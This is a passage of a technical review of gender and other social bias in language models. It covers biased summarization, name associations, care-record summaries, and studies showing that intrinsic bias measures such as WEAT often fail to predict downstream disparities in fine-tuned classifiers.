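*Inclusion bias* means that a person's gender affects whether the summary mentions them. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of a mention for the more and less favored gender, the score is

[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] − 1

All seven summarizers scored between 0.00 and 0.04. A score of 0.04 could mean that summaries mention 51% of the men and 50% of the women, or the reverse. When Steen and Markert told one of the Llama-2 models to focus on women, its score rose to 0.71, which shows that the measure can detect a real preference. The negative result is therefore convincing for news. Steen and Markert caution that selecting content from news may be unusually easy, since articles tend to put the important facts first, and that bias could still appear in harder settings.

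*Hallucination bias* measures gender imbalance among people who appear in the summary but not in the article. The score is the distance between the male share of these invented people and one half, so the maximum is 0.5. The summarizers scored from 0.31 to 0.44, all skewed toward men, which means that 81% to 94% of the invented people whose gender could be identified were men.

Much of BART's apparent stereotype in favor of men's names seems to come from the fine-tuning data rather than from pretraining. After fine-tuning on CNN-DM, BART often added CNN contributors, such as Bob Greene and David Frum, who were not in the source article. After fine-tuning on XSum, which comes from the BBC, it most often added the BBC contributor Farai Sevenzo, who appeared 352 times. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so BART almost certainly learned to credit these men from the fine-tuning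 data.

Other inventions probably do depend on pretraining. The models sometimes restored the original name of a politician whose first name Steen and Markert had changed, or added a first name that the article left out. Frequent examples from Llama-2 were Mikhail Gorbachev, Erich Honecker and Richard Nixon. Most leaders in the news at the time were men, so restoring their names mostly produces men's names. A model can do this by linking a surname to an individual, without any general association about men. Surnames cannot be the whole explanation, however, because changing them too made little difference to most models' scores.

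The result closest to a gender stereotype came from a broader test of whether summaries of the male and female versions of an article differed. Steen and Markert neutralized names and pronouns, then checked whether each summary was more similar to summaries of the same article with the same gender. This comparison identified the gender about 62% of the time for BART fine-tuned on XSum and 52% to 55% of the time for Llama-2, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the most distinctive summaries, they found that this version of BART drew attention to the gender of women appointed to powerful positions. Its summaries contained "first woman" or "first female" 23 times, "first man" once and "first male" never. One summary called Melissa Levin her company's first female executive, which the article did not say.

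Twenty-three cases are few among thousands of summaries, and they may come from a handful of articles, since each article appeared in 20 versions. BART fine-tuned on CNN-DM did not show the pattern. The model may have learned it from XSum, or XSum's looser summaries may have made an existing association more likely to appear.

A parallel test with stereotypically Black and white names found little inclusion bias except in BART fine-tuned on XSum, which scored 0.17 and favored the Black names.

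Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, repeated the gender test on eight newer models. Inclusion bias was again low, at no more than 0.09, and hallucination bias ranged from 0.26 to 0.50. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest hallucination score, which Mekky and colleagues interpret as a problem with factual reliability. But as Steen and Markert define it, the score measures the gender imbalance among invented people, not how often a model invents them. A model that invented no women would score 0.50 whether it invented one man in 1,366 summaries or a thousand.

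### Names that point to famous people

Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, measured links between names and individuals in language models. They gave models a text that ended in a first name and recorded the most likely next word. GPT2-XL gave "Trump" a probability of 71% after "Donald" alone, 99% when the text was about a CNN report, and still 34% when the text introduced Donald as the writer's best friend.

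The strength of these links varied with the training text. Given the CNN sentence and the first names of people often in the news, GPT2-XL, trained on web pages, produced the famous surname for 62% of the names, while the original GPT, trained on fiction, did so for 7%. The models also differ in size, but much smaller versions of GPT-2 scored about as high as GPT2-XL.

The links affected longer texts too. Shwartz and colleagues had each model complete "[Name] is a" 50 times per name, then trained classifiers to distinguish one name's completions from those of another name of the same gender. For GPT2-XL, the classifiers scored 0.97 for "Bernie" and 0.92 for "Donald", against an average of 0.55, where 1 is perfect. Completions for "Donald" were also unusually negative, but fame does not explain every such case, since GPT2-XL's most negative completions were for "Alice".

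To test whether names affect a downstream task, the researchers wrote 26 short reading-comprehension templates involving two people and filled them with pairs of names of the same gender. Swapping the names should not change which role the model picks. In RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the swap changed the answer in 9.8% of cases overall and in 35% of cases involving the name "Hillary". When the same pretrained model was fine-tuned on Winogrande, a set of puzzles that use names generically, the swap changed the answer in only 2.5% of cases. As with nationality, the effect of a name depended heavily on the task data.

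These experiments mostly measure the association in one set of models and the task in another, so they are not quite a test of transfer. Only XLNet appears in both. Its larger version completed more famous surnames than the smaller one and changed its answers about twice as often (14.8% against 7.3%). That fits the idea that models with stronger associations do more harm, but it compares only two models, and the smaller one answered just 54.5% of the questions correctly. A model that always chose the first person mentioned could get about half right without ever changing its answer.

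The individual names give even less support. The five names that most often changed the larger XLNet's answers were Emily, Irma, Thomas, Jennifer and Christine. None of them is among the ten names with the most recognizable completions from that model. The published lists are too short to calculate a proper correlation, but a strong link between the two measures should have produced some overlap.

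### Care records with the gender swapped

Emphasis matters more in summaries of care records than in news summaries because it could affect how much help someone receives. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, studied descriptions of older people's needs written by social workers in London. Rickman used Llama 3 to prepare matching male and female versions of 617 descriptions, then had four models summarize each version at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

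Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in sentiment, topics or individual words. The older models BART and T5 showed some. For example, BART used "unwise" 12 times about women and 5 times about men, and in one case it added a sentence about a woman's unwise decisions that was missing from the man's summary. Google's Gemma, released in 2024, the same year as Llama 3, showed the largest differences.

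| Word in Gemma's summaries | Female versions | Male versions |
|---|---|---|
| disabled | 1 | 18 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Gemma described men's needs more directly than women's. One man had a "complex medical history" in his summary, while an otherwise identical woman had a "medical history" in hers. In another pair, the man went into hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, which became "health complications" in the woman's summary. The differences across all of Gemma's summaries were less striking, with words about physical health about 5% more common for men and words about mental health about 8% more common.

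The difference in the use of the word "text" arises because Gemma more often began women's summaries with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs". This phrase takes up space that could have held a diagnosis, so it may have caused some of the omissions. However, if space were the problem, one would expect the gender gap in sentiment to depend on the length limit, and it did not do so significantly.

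Gemma's summaries were also more negative about men, because they stated men's problems more plainly. In a care service that allocates help by need, women risk getting less help because their needs sound milder. Someone who looked only at sentiment might instead conclude that the model was biased against men.

Llama 3's encouraging result may not generalize. Llama 3 had rewritten the records before the test, so it was summarizing its own wording. Rickman also notes that other researchers found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized material from Wikipedia.

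### Outputs without a probe

Ladhak and colleagues could connect wrong nationalities to pretraining because they had probed the same BART and PEGASUS models before fine-tuning. Steen and Markert, Mekky and colleagues, and Rickman examined only outputs, so their swaps cannot show where a model learned to respond to gender.

Gemma could have produced the summaries Rickman observed either because it learned in pretraining to link disability with men or because it learned in post-training to write more delicately about women. Llama 3's equal treatment of men and women does not show that it has no gender associations, since it could have strong ones that do not affect this task.

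An instruction alone can also create a disparity. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model wrote essays about male and female biographies, and the researchers measured how much of the wording presented the person as an active agent. The scores were nearly equal with a neutral prompt, at 0.61 for men and 0.59 for women, but a biased prompt lowered the score for women to 0.29 and barely changed the score for men.

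Conversely, some studies measure associations without a downstream task. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models fill a blank with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were less stereotypically male, as well as older, more popular and white. The preference for less stereotypically male names would not predict the mostly male inventions in news summaries. These results do not contradict each other, because the models and tasks differ, but they show why a probe and a task need to use the same model.

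### Inventions, shifts of emphasis and omissions

A factuality check tests whether the source supports each claim in a summary. It works well when a summary generated by BART describes a French writer as South Korean, because the source article contradicts the claim.

Other stereotypes can cause errors of this kind. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, gave seven models short texts and multiple-choice questions about who did what. They swapped the characters' social attributes so that the same events either fit a stereotype or went against it. In 32 of 35 combinations of model and type of bias, the models made significantly more errors when the text went against the stereotype. They were also more confident when they wrongly chose the person from the contrasting group than when they made other errors. Checking the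 answer against the text would expose such a mistake, but checking the model's confidence might not. Zhang and colleagues did not measure each model's associations separately, so their results, too, are evidence about outputs.

The claim about the "first female executive" is harder to classify. The article does not support it but may not contradict it either, in which case a check that looks only for contradictions would miss it. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) makes a similar distinction for meeting summaries, scoring pronouns that contradict someone's stated gender separately from pronouns the model assumed without evidence. The study's measure of summary quality ignores both, so a summary can misgender someone and still receive the top quality score.

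Even a strict fact-check does not catch a shift of emphasis. "Mr Smith is disabled" and "Mrs Smith is a wheelchair user" can both be true of the same record, and the difference shows only when someone compares the two summaries. When a summary omits something, there is no claim to check. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented one. A check for invented diagnoses would therefore have passed nearly all of Gemma's summaries, including those that left out women's conditions.

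*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) examines what summaries leave out of interviews in which Americans told their life stories, and whether those omissions reflect bias. Psychology researchers who read eight interviews in full found that summaries left out a brother's death and a woman's account of childhood abuse. Those are serious failures, but they could happen to anyone's story, so showing bias requires a comparison between groups. Subbiah and colleagues therefore had three models summarize the same interviews with and without a sentence stating the speaker's race and gender. With the sentence, all three models less often listed self-awareness or personal growth among the values of Black men. Most of the differences in the study were small, and leaving personal growth out of a list of values does not make the list false.

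A model may also omit details more often for one group and invent them more often for another. In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) scored summaries of biomedical studies on whether they kept the source's age details and whether they invented any. Summaries of studies on adults were the least faithful overall, but invented details were more common for underrepresented populations. A developer who checked only for inventions could therefore miss the group with the least faithful summaries.

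## Why early comparisons of bias measures found no link

Most studies of summaries measured a model's outputs but not its associations. Researchers who measured both often found no relationship between them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues reported the best-known result of this kind in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020; conference version 2021). They advised other researchers to test applications directly instead of relying on intrinsic measures. Later experiments showed that changing the probe's words can produce a strong correlation where there was none, and that changing its dataset can eliminate a strong one.

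### The word embedding association test

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied word embeddings, which are older and simpler than models like BERT. An embedding gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that stays the same in every sentence. These vectors are learned from text, and words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Developers used them as input to systems for particular tasks, so embeddings were an early form of pretraining.

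Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which they modeled on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of how closely people connect two concepts. Using an embedding trained on web text, they reproduced a range of biases already known from human subjects.

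WEAT needs two lists of target words, X and Y (such as career words and family words), and two lists of attribute words, A and B (such as male words and female words). It compares vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The association of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

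and the effect size for the whole test is

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Here is an invented example with two jobs in each target list and one word in each attribute list.

| Word | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| programmer (X) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| engineer (X) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| librarian (Y) | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
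| nurse (Y) | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The means are 0.2 for X and −0.2 for Y, a difference of 0.4. The standard deviation is about 0.22, so d is about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2.

If all four associations shrink to a tenth of their size, the difference and the standard deviation both shrink tenfold, so d is still 1.8. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two lists separate rather than how strong the associations are, which makes it poorly suited to testing whether weaker associations lead to less harm.

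WEAT is also sensitive to word frequency and to the choice of words, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Its inventors meant it to show that a bias exists, but other researchers later used it for the harder task of predicting how biased a system would be.

### Hundreds of systems built on altered embeddings

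To test that use, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained embeddings with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and made the stereotypes in them stronger or weaker. In one method, they removed up to 5% of the training text. Removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens a stereotype, while removing sentences like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. In the other method, they adjusted the trained embeddings directly, moving pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" further apart or closer together.

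For each version of the vectors, the researchers calculated WEAT, froze the vectors, trained a new system on them and measured its downstream disparity. This was an intervention because they changed the associations themselves, although they reported the results as correlations.

Some of the systems resolved pronouns in English and were tested on WinoBias. Others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The disparities were differences between groups in precision and recall. For hate speech, precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful tweets that the system flags.

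Pronoun resolution gave the clearest result, with a moderate positive correlation for word2vec but none for fastText. English hate speech detection showed no overall correlation. When Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues analyzed the two methods of altering the embeddings separately, the correlation for recall was moderately positive with adjusted vectors and moderately negative with altered training text. In Spanish, they measured disparities in detecting hate speech against women and against migrants. Neither showed a positive correlation except in one narrow condition, where they attribute the correlation to noise.

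Even the unaltered embeddings produced gender gaps in opposite directions. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women. With word2vec, trained on the same kind of data, it was 4 points lower.

These results are good evidence against using WEAT's standard word lists to judge whether a system has become fairer. They are weaker evidence that associations do not affect tasks, because the lists may have measured the wrong associations. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that if the measures do not correlate for simple embeddings, they are unlikely to correlate for more complicated models. But more complicated models also allow other probes, some of which have done much better than WEAT.

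### Matching the words

One of the standard tests, WEAT 7, measures whether math words are closer to male words and arts words to female ones. WinoBias tests whether a system connects "he" with "physician" and "she" with "secretary". Both concern gender, but an embedding could improve on one and not the other.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) therefore repeated the English experiments with words taken from the task data. For WinoBias, they used its stereotyped occupations and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they looked for words typical of hateful tweets and of each group, then picked the final lists by hand. They made 45 embeddings for each setting and added a comparison between white-sounding and African-American-sounding tweets. The table gives the range of rank correlations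 between WEAT and the downstream disparities.

| Task | Standard WEAT words | Words from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution, word2vec | −0.16 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Pronoun resolution, fastText | −0.22 to −0.08 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, by gender of target | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, by dialect | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

For pronoun resolution, the correlation was either almost zero or very strong, depending on the choice of words. With the matched words, a second intrinsic measure, which trains a small classifier on the attribute words, gave moderate correlations of 0.56 to 0.67.

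However, Katô and Miyao used the matched words to alter the embeddings as well as to probe them, whereas the embeddings in the middle column had altered associations for words like "math" and "family". The result shows that changing the associations of particular occupations changes how a system resolves pronouns for them, and that WEAT can track this, but not that better probe words alone would have changed the 2021 result. WEAT was also a poor guide to the size of the disparity. Systems built on embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still scored about 0.1 higher on stereotyped sentences in F1, which combines precision and recall.

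Katô and Miyao say they could not establish why matching the words did so little for hate speech. They suggest that a pronoun system has to link one occupation to one pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures, while a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

There may still be a weak relationship. If an embedding associates African-American-sounding words with hateful ones, a classifier that uses it should wrongly flag more harmless tweets in that dialect, which lowers precision, and catch more of the hateful ones, which raises recall. Katô and Miyao judge that their results do not match such expectations well, because the correlations are small. But with matched words, all eight correlations for precision and recall, across both algorithms and both types of bias, have the expected sign. This is weak evidence at most, because only one correlation is statistically significant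 and the eight are not independent.

### Probing the fine-tuned model

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, studied RoBERTa instead of embeddings. They fine-tuned it on ordinary task data and on versions of that data edited to reduce gender bias, for example by removing gendered words or by adding copies of sentences with the genders swapped. They trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict gender from the fine-tuned model's internal representations. They scored the probe by *compression*, which is higher when the probe needs few examples to learn to predict gender.

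For pronoun resolution, compression predicted the disparity well. A linear fit on compression explained 82% of the variation in the main WinoBias measure (R² = 0.82), compared with only 25% for a version of WEAT adapted to models like RoBERTa (R² = 0.25).

For a classifier that predicts a person's occupation from a biography, R² was much lower, between 0.001 and 0.35 depending on the disparity measure. Freezing the fine-tuned model and retraining its output layer on the unedited data raised R² for most measures, to as much as 0.57. Some of the edits had mainly changed the output layer. For instance, training on equal numbers of men and women in each occupation cut the correlation between the classifier's gender gaps and the share of women in each occupation from 0.76 to 0.32, but retraining the output layer raised it back to 0.70. Probing the internal representations can reveal this kind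 of superficial fix.

The two tasks may also differ because the probes measured different things. In pronoun resolution, the probe measured a stereotype association, because it predicted the stereotypical gender of an occupation from its representation, with the pronouns hidden. In the biography task, the probe predicted the gender of the person described, which the text often states. A RoBERTa with random weights, which has not learned any stereotypes, scored 5.61 on this second probe, higher than the 4.12 of the model fine-tuned on ordinary data.

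The study has a more basic limit as evidence about transfer from pretraining. All of the models in the main comparison started from the same pretrained RoBERTa, and Orgad and colleagues probed them after fine-tuning. The correlations show that a disparity can leave traces in the fine-tuned model, but those traces could come from the task data rather than pretraining.

### Moving the probe to another dataset

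In these experiments the probe and the task used the same dataset. Orgad and Belinkov (2022, *Choose Your Lenses*) tested how much that mattered by running the gender probe on the biography classifiers with sentences from WinoBias instead. The models and the downstream disparity stayed the same, but r² fell from 0.567 to 0.025.

The higher figure was already a favorable case. It matches the best result Orgad and colleagues report for biographies, which came after retraining the output layer. Before retraining, the same measure gave 0.20. Still, the fall to almost zero is striking, and Orgad and Belinkov found no correlation for any of the other disparity measures either. They conclude that a probe should use data closely related to the task. This is sensible advice, but it makes intrinsic scores less useful, because much of the appeal of scoring a pretrained model was that one score might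 apply to tasks its developer had not yet thought of.

A probe's result can change when only the sentence around a word changes. To measure associations in BERT, researchers often put words into templates that they consider neutral, such as "This is the ___". Delobelle and colleagues drew 20 random sets of occupations and scored them with nine such templates. If the templates were neutral, they should have ranked the sets in much the same order, but many of the correlations between templates were weak and some were negative. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" had a slight negative correlation, although they contain the same words.

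Some of the inconsistency between probes came from scoring BERT's representation of the whole sentence, which includes the template. Scoring only the representation of the inserted word gave more consistent results. Two probes with conflicting results cannot both predict the same downstream disparity, so some of the missing correlations must be due to unreliable probes.

### Mismatched measures and noisy tests

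*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun et al., 2022) compared 19 pretrained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. It measured associations in three ways, then tested toxicity classifiers and generated text for disparities by gender, race and religion. Only a few of the positive correlations were significant. The correlation between StereoSet scores and stereotypes in generated text ranged from −0.32 to 0.10.

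One possible reason was that an intrinsic measure used pleasant and unpleasant words, while some of the downstream tests concerned toxicity. Replacing those words with toxic and non-toxic ones raised the measure's correlation with gender disparities in the toxicity of generated text from 0.21 to 0.91. For race, the same change left the correlation at 0.41.

Some of the prompts about religion were toxic or stereotyped, which could make the text generated for some religions worse regardless of the model's associations. Filtering out the more extreme prompts changed one correlation from −0.42 to 0.11. Generation settings also affected the results. Doubling the sampling temperature, which makes generated text more varied, raised the share of GPT-2's sentences classed as negative from 4.6% to 15.6%.

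These checks identify real defects, but most of them did not produce a convincing correlation where none had been found. Cao and colleagues could use only 12 of the 19 models for generated text, and with 12 data points a correlation has to be nearly 0.6 to be statistically significant. Katô and Miyao add that none of the 19 had been debiased, so the models may not have differed enough in bias to reveal a relationship. Sivakumar and colleagues later avoided comparing unlike quantities by using the same measure before and after prompting.

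Measures of bias in newer models give conflicting results even when all of them are based on outputs. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on stereotypes from Nepal and found a weak and often negative correlation between how far a model agreed with a stereotype and whether it produced the same stereotype when completing a text. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* reports that ten audit tools found bias in ten leading models but ranked the models differently.

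### Comparing occupations and comparing models

Some studies disagree because they test different claims of the bias transfer hypothesis. They may measure an *across-group correlation*, which compares groups or occupations within one model, or an *across-model correlation*, which compares the overall scores of many models.

Suppose that three models have the following associations and downstream gaps, in percentage points. Positive numbers favor men and negative numbers favor women.

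| Model | Association: surgeon, teacher, nurse | Average size | Downstream gap: surgeon, teacher, nurse | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 0, −30 | 20.0 | 5, 0, −5 | 3.3 |
| B | 20, 0, −20 | 13.3 | 15, 0, −15 | 10.0 |
| C | 10, 0, −10 | 6.7 | 10, 0, −10 | 6.7 |

Within each of models A, B and C, the correlation between associations and gaps across occupations is 1.0. Across the three models, the correlation between the average size of the associations and the average size of the gaps is −0.5, and model A has the strongest associations but the smallest gaps.

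A researcher who studied only model A could correctly report that its associations carry over to the task, even though comparing all three models would show that stronger associations do not mean larger gaps. A buyer who relied on that report and chose model C for its weak associations would get gaps twice as large as A's.

Pooling the data can hide the difference. The correlation across all nine pairs of numbers is 0.79, but it comes entirely from the pattern across occupations, so it isn't evidence that more biased models do more harm.

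Published studies differ in which of these comparisons they make. The correlations of about 0.8 between name associations and wrong nationalities were measured across countries within one summarizer, whereas Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues and Cao and colleagues compared embeddings or models. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes earlier findings as weak correlations under fine-tuning and stronger ones under prompting and in summarization. Some of that difference may come from what was compared, because the summarization result it cites was measured across countries. Those summarizers were also fine-tuned.

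Research on models that connect images and text is similarly split. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP and related models, which place pictures and sentences in a shared space so that a picture can retrieve the nearest sentences. They tested whether, within a model, the photos of a group's members that lay closer to negative words also retrieved more negative words. The correlation averaged 0.83 over 114 analyses.

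Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, compared ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same language model, trained the connection on the same data, and measured disparities in how the combined models answered questions about images and wrote captions. None of their 28 correlations across models was significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

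These two studies differ in more than the unit of comparison. Ghate and colleagues did no further training, and their retrieval task ranks sentences by nearly the same similarities that their probe measures, so a high correlation is not very surprising. Ramos and colleagues found that training made their models' representations much more alike, raising the average similarity from 0.940 to 0.994. Models this similar leave little variation for the original associations to explain.

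### Choices to make before measuring transfer

Researchers who choose the groups, words and data after seeing the results can find a correlation to support almost any view of transfer. They should make these choices beforehand, based on the downstream task.

Both measurements need to cover the same groups. Cao and colleagues had compared scores that covered partly different racial groups, and limiting the scores to four shared groups changed one correlation from −0.18 to 0.08. The comparison also needs to account for which group a model is biased against. Cao and colleagues summarized each model by how much its scores varied between groups, so a model biased against Muslims could get the same score as one equally biased against Christians.

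The words in a bias test should name the attributes that matter in the task, and a new language may need new lists. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues rewrote the lists in an existing Spanish translation of WEAT because almost all the nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, like *ciencia* and *escultura*. Spanish words with the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the test would have mixed the effects of grammar and stereotype.

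Changing a dataset's composition can reverse a result, even when its source stays the same. Orgad and Belinkov tested one biography classifier on the original test set and on a version with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. The correlation between the gender gap in precision and the share of women in each occupation was 0.71 on the original set and −0.89 on the balanced one. A likely reason is that the original set contains few male nurses, so a man whom the classifier labels a nurse often has another occupation. With equal numbers, the classifier's tendency to label women as nurses produces more false labels for women. Similarly, Ramos and colleagues ranked one CLIP model fourth least gender-biased over a whole image collection, but it was the most biased on pictures containing guitars.

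The unit of comparison should depend on whether the measurement will be used to choose a model or to find the groups most at risk within one.

Finally, the researcher should decide how many models, training runs and tests to base the conclusion on. Delobelle and colleagues compared intrinsic measures with a biography task across only five models. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant, so a weaker link could be missed. Running many tests increases the risk of finding a false link, since testing 28 pairs of unrelated measures would produce one or two significant correlations by chance.

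Repeated runs can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Orgad and colleagues repeated their pronoun experiment with many random seeds, but the results fall mainly into two clusters. Models trained with gender-swapped sentences had lower compression and smaller disparities than models trained without them. Running more seeds would make the estimates for each cluster more precise, but the high R² would still depend mostly on this one difference in training data.

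## Occupation and toxicity classifiers fine-tuned from RoBERTa

Measuring the correlation between associations and disparities does not show where a disparity came from. To find out, Steed and colleagues altered the pretrained model, the fine-tuning data or both, trained a classifier from each version, and compared the disparities. They concluded that the fine-tuning data matter much more than the pretrained association, although one of their experiments complicates that conclusion.

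### The two tasks and how to score them

Both classifiers started from the base version of RoBERTa, which has 125 million weights. One read web biographies without their pronouns and chose among 28 occupations. Its dataset had over 400,000 biographies. To measure RoBERTa's associations before fine-tuning, Steed and colleagues used sentences such as "[pronoun] is a [occupation]" and calculated

association = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

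Here p is the probability of the sentence with that pronoun, and π is the same probability with the occupation blanked out. A positive score means naming the occupation favors "she".

The downstream measure was the true positive rate for she/her biographies divided by the rate for he/him biographies, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. For nurses, the true positive rate is the share of nurses' biographies that the classifier labels as nurses. The classifier was 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly from a he/him biography as from a she/her one, so the ratio for surgeons was about 0.77.

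The other classifier judged whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic. Its dataset had just under 130,000 human-labeled comments. The study examined 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim". To measure RoBERTa's associations with these terms, the researchers gave it sentences like "[identity] people are ___", took its 20 most likely words for the blank, and used a sentiment classifier to score how negative those words were.

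They measured false positives in the downstream classifier. For each term, they compared the share of harmless comments mentioning it that the classifier flagged as toxic with the share it flagged among all harmless comments. The formula printed in the paper conditions on toxic comments, which would measure missed abuse, but the text clearly describes false positives. A website that used a classifier with a high false positive rate for "gay" would delete harmless comments by people discussing their own lives.

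Before any intervention, associations and disparities were correlated at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Either transfer or stereotypes in the task data could have produced these correlations.

### Changing the pretrained model

In the most drastic intervention, Steed and colleagues skipped pretraining and fine-tuned a RoBERTa with random weights, which could not have learned any stereotypes beforehand. In other versions, they kept the pretraining but added random noise to the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector.

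They also tried SentDebias, a method that estimates which directions in the embedding space represent gender and then subtracts each vector's component along them:

ĥ = h − γ · (component of h along the gender directions)

At γ = 1 the component disappears. The researchers tried values from −50 to 50, the negative ones to strengthen the component.

The table shows how well the scores after each change correlated with those of the unmodified model.

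| Change to the pretrained model | Occupations: associations | Occupations: disparities | Identity terms: associations | Identity terms: disparities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias (γ = 50) | 0.87 | 0.96 | not reported | not reported |

The first row is the strongest evidence in the study. Without pretraining, the occupation classifier had none of the original associations, yet it still made nearly the same pattern of errors, so the biographies alone were enough to produce that pattern.

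The rest of the table also gives little support to the bias transfer hypothesis. In the occupation task, uniform noise changed the stereotype associations least but the disparities most.

The occupation gaps do not seem to have shrunk much, which the high correlations alone could not show. The gap for surgeons stayed at about 1.3 however strongly the researchers applied SentDebias. For toxicity, adding noise or skipping pretraining moved the median disparity modestly closer to zero, but the largest disparities, such as the one for "gay", stayed the same or grew.

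Even that modest reduction is hard to interpret, because the toxicity classifier was much less accurate without pretraining. It classified 67.4% of comments correctly, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained one. A classifier that wrongly flags a third of all harmless comments can't flag any group at more than three times the overall rate, so the ratio can shrink just because the classifier has become worse. The occupation result is more convincing because accuracy fell less, from 86.3% to 80.4%.

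SentDebias is a weaker test than it looks because it leaves most of the association in place, so it can't show what would happen if the association were gone. Subtracting a component 50 times, when once would remove it, leaves a component 49 times as large pointing the other way. The method lowered RoBERTa's pronoun scores, by about 0.3 for nurses, but the pattern across occupations stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.87.

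### What the regression adds

If pretraining text and biographies both link nurses with "she", the share of she/her biographies in each occupation might account for the correlation of 0.43. Steed and colleagues tested this with a regression:

log(ratio) = β₀ + β₁ · association + β₂ · share of she/her biographies + f + c

The terms f and c allow for a different baseline for each sentence template and each version of the model.

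Across the pretrained versions, β₂, the coefficient on an occupation's she/her share, was 0.633. A share 10 percentage points higher therefore went with a log ratio about 0.063 higher, or a ratio about 6.5% higher. The coefficient on the association, β₁, was −0.018. A drop of 0.3 in the association, the size SentDebias achieved for nurses, went with a ratio only 0.5% higher. If the association transferred, β₁ would be positive, because a weaker link between nurses and "she" should make she/her nurses harder to recognize.

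In the unmodified model, the association on its own explained 3% of the variation in the ratio. Adding the she/her share raised this to 50% and turned the association's coefficient from positive to negative. One would expect this if the association predicted disparities only because both reflect the same stereotypes.

The regression gives each version of the model its own baseline, so the coefficients come from comparing occupations within a version rather than comparing a debiased model with an untreated one. The 0.5% is therefore a correlation across groups and does not measure the effect of debiasing.

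The comparison also favors the variable with less measurement error. The researchers could count she/her biographies exactly, whereas scores from sentence templates are noisy. With a single score per occupation, the correlation of 0.43 corresponds to 18% of the variation, but with a separate score for each template, the association explained only 3%. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, call the findings inconclusive because the templates may not be neutral. This objection is a serious one for the regression, but it doesn't apply to the experiment without pretraining, where the disparities appeared regardless of what a probe might have measured.

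For toxicity, an increase of 0.1 in negative sentiment, about one standard deviation, was associated with a 3.7% increase in false positives. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% increase. Steed and colleagues infer that the dataset matters more here too, but the comparison depends on whether terms typically differ by 10 points.

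In their appendix, the coefficient on the association in the unmodified toxicity model was 0.569 before they added the share of toxic mentions and 0.568 afterward. The toxic comments in the training data therefore did not account for the association, whereas the she/her share did for occupations. With an alternative probe, the coefficient fell from 0.40 to 0.29 and was no longer significant, so the evidence is mixed, but it is still a reason to doubt that the two tasks work the same way.

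### Deleting the identity terms

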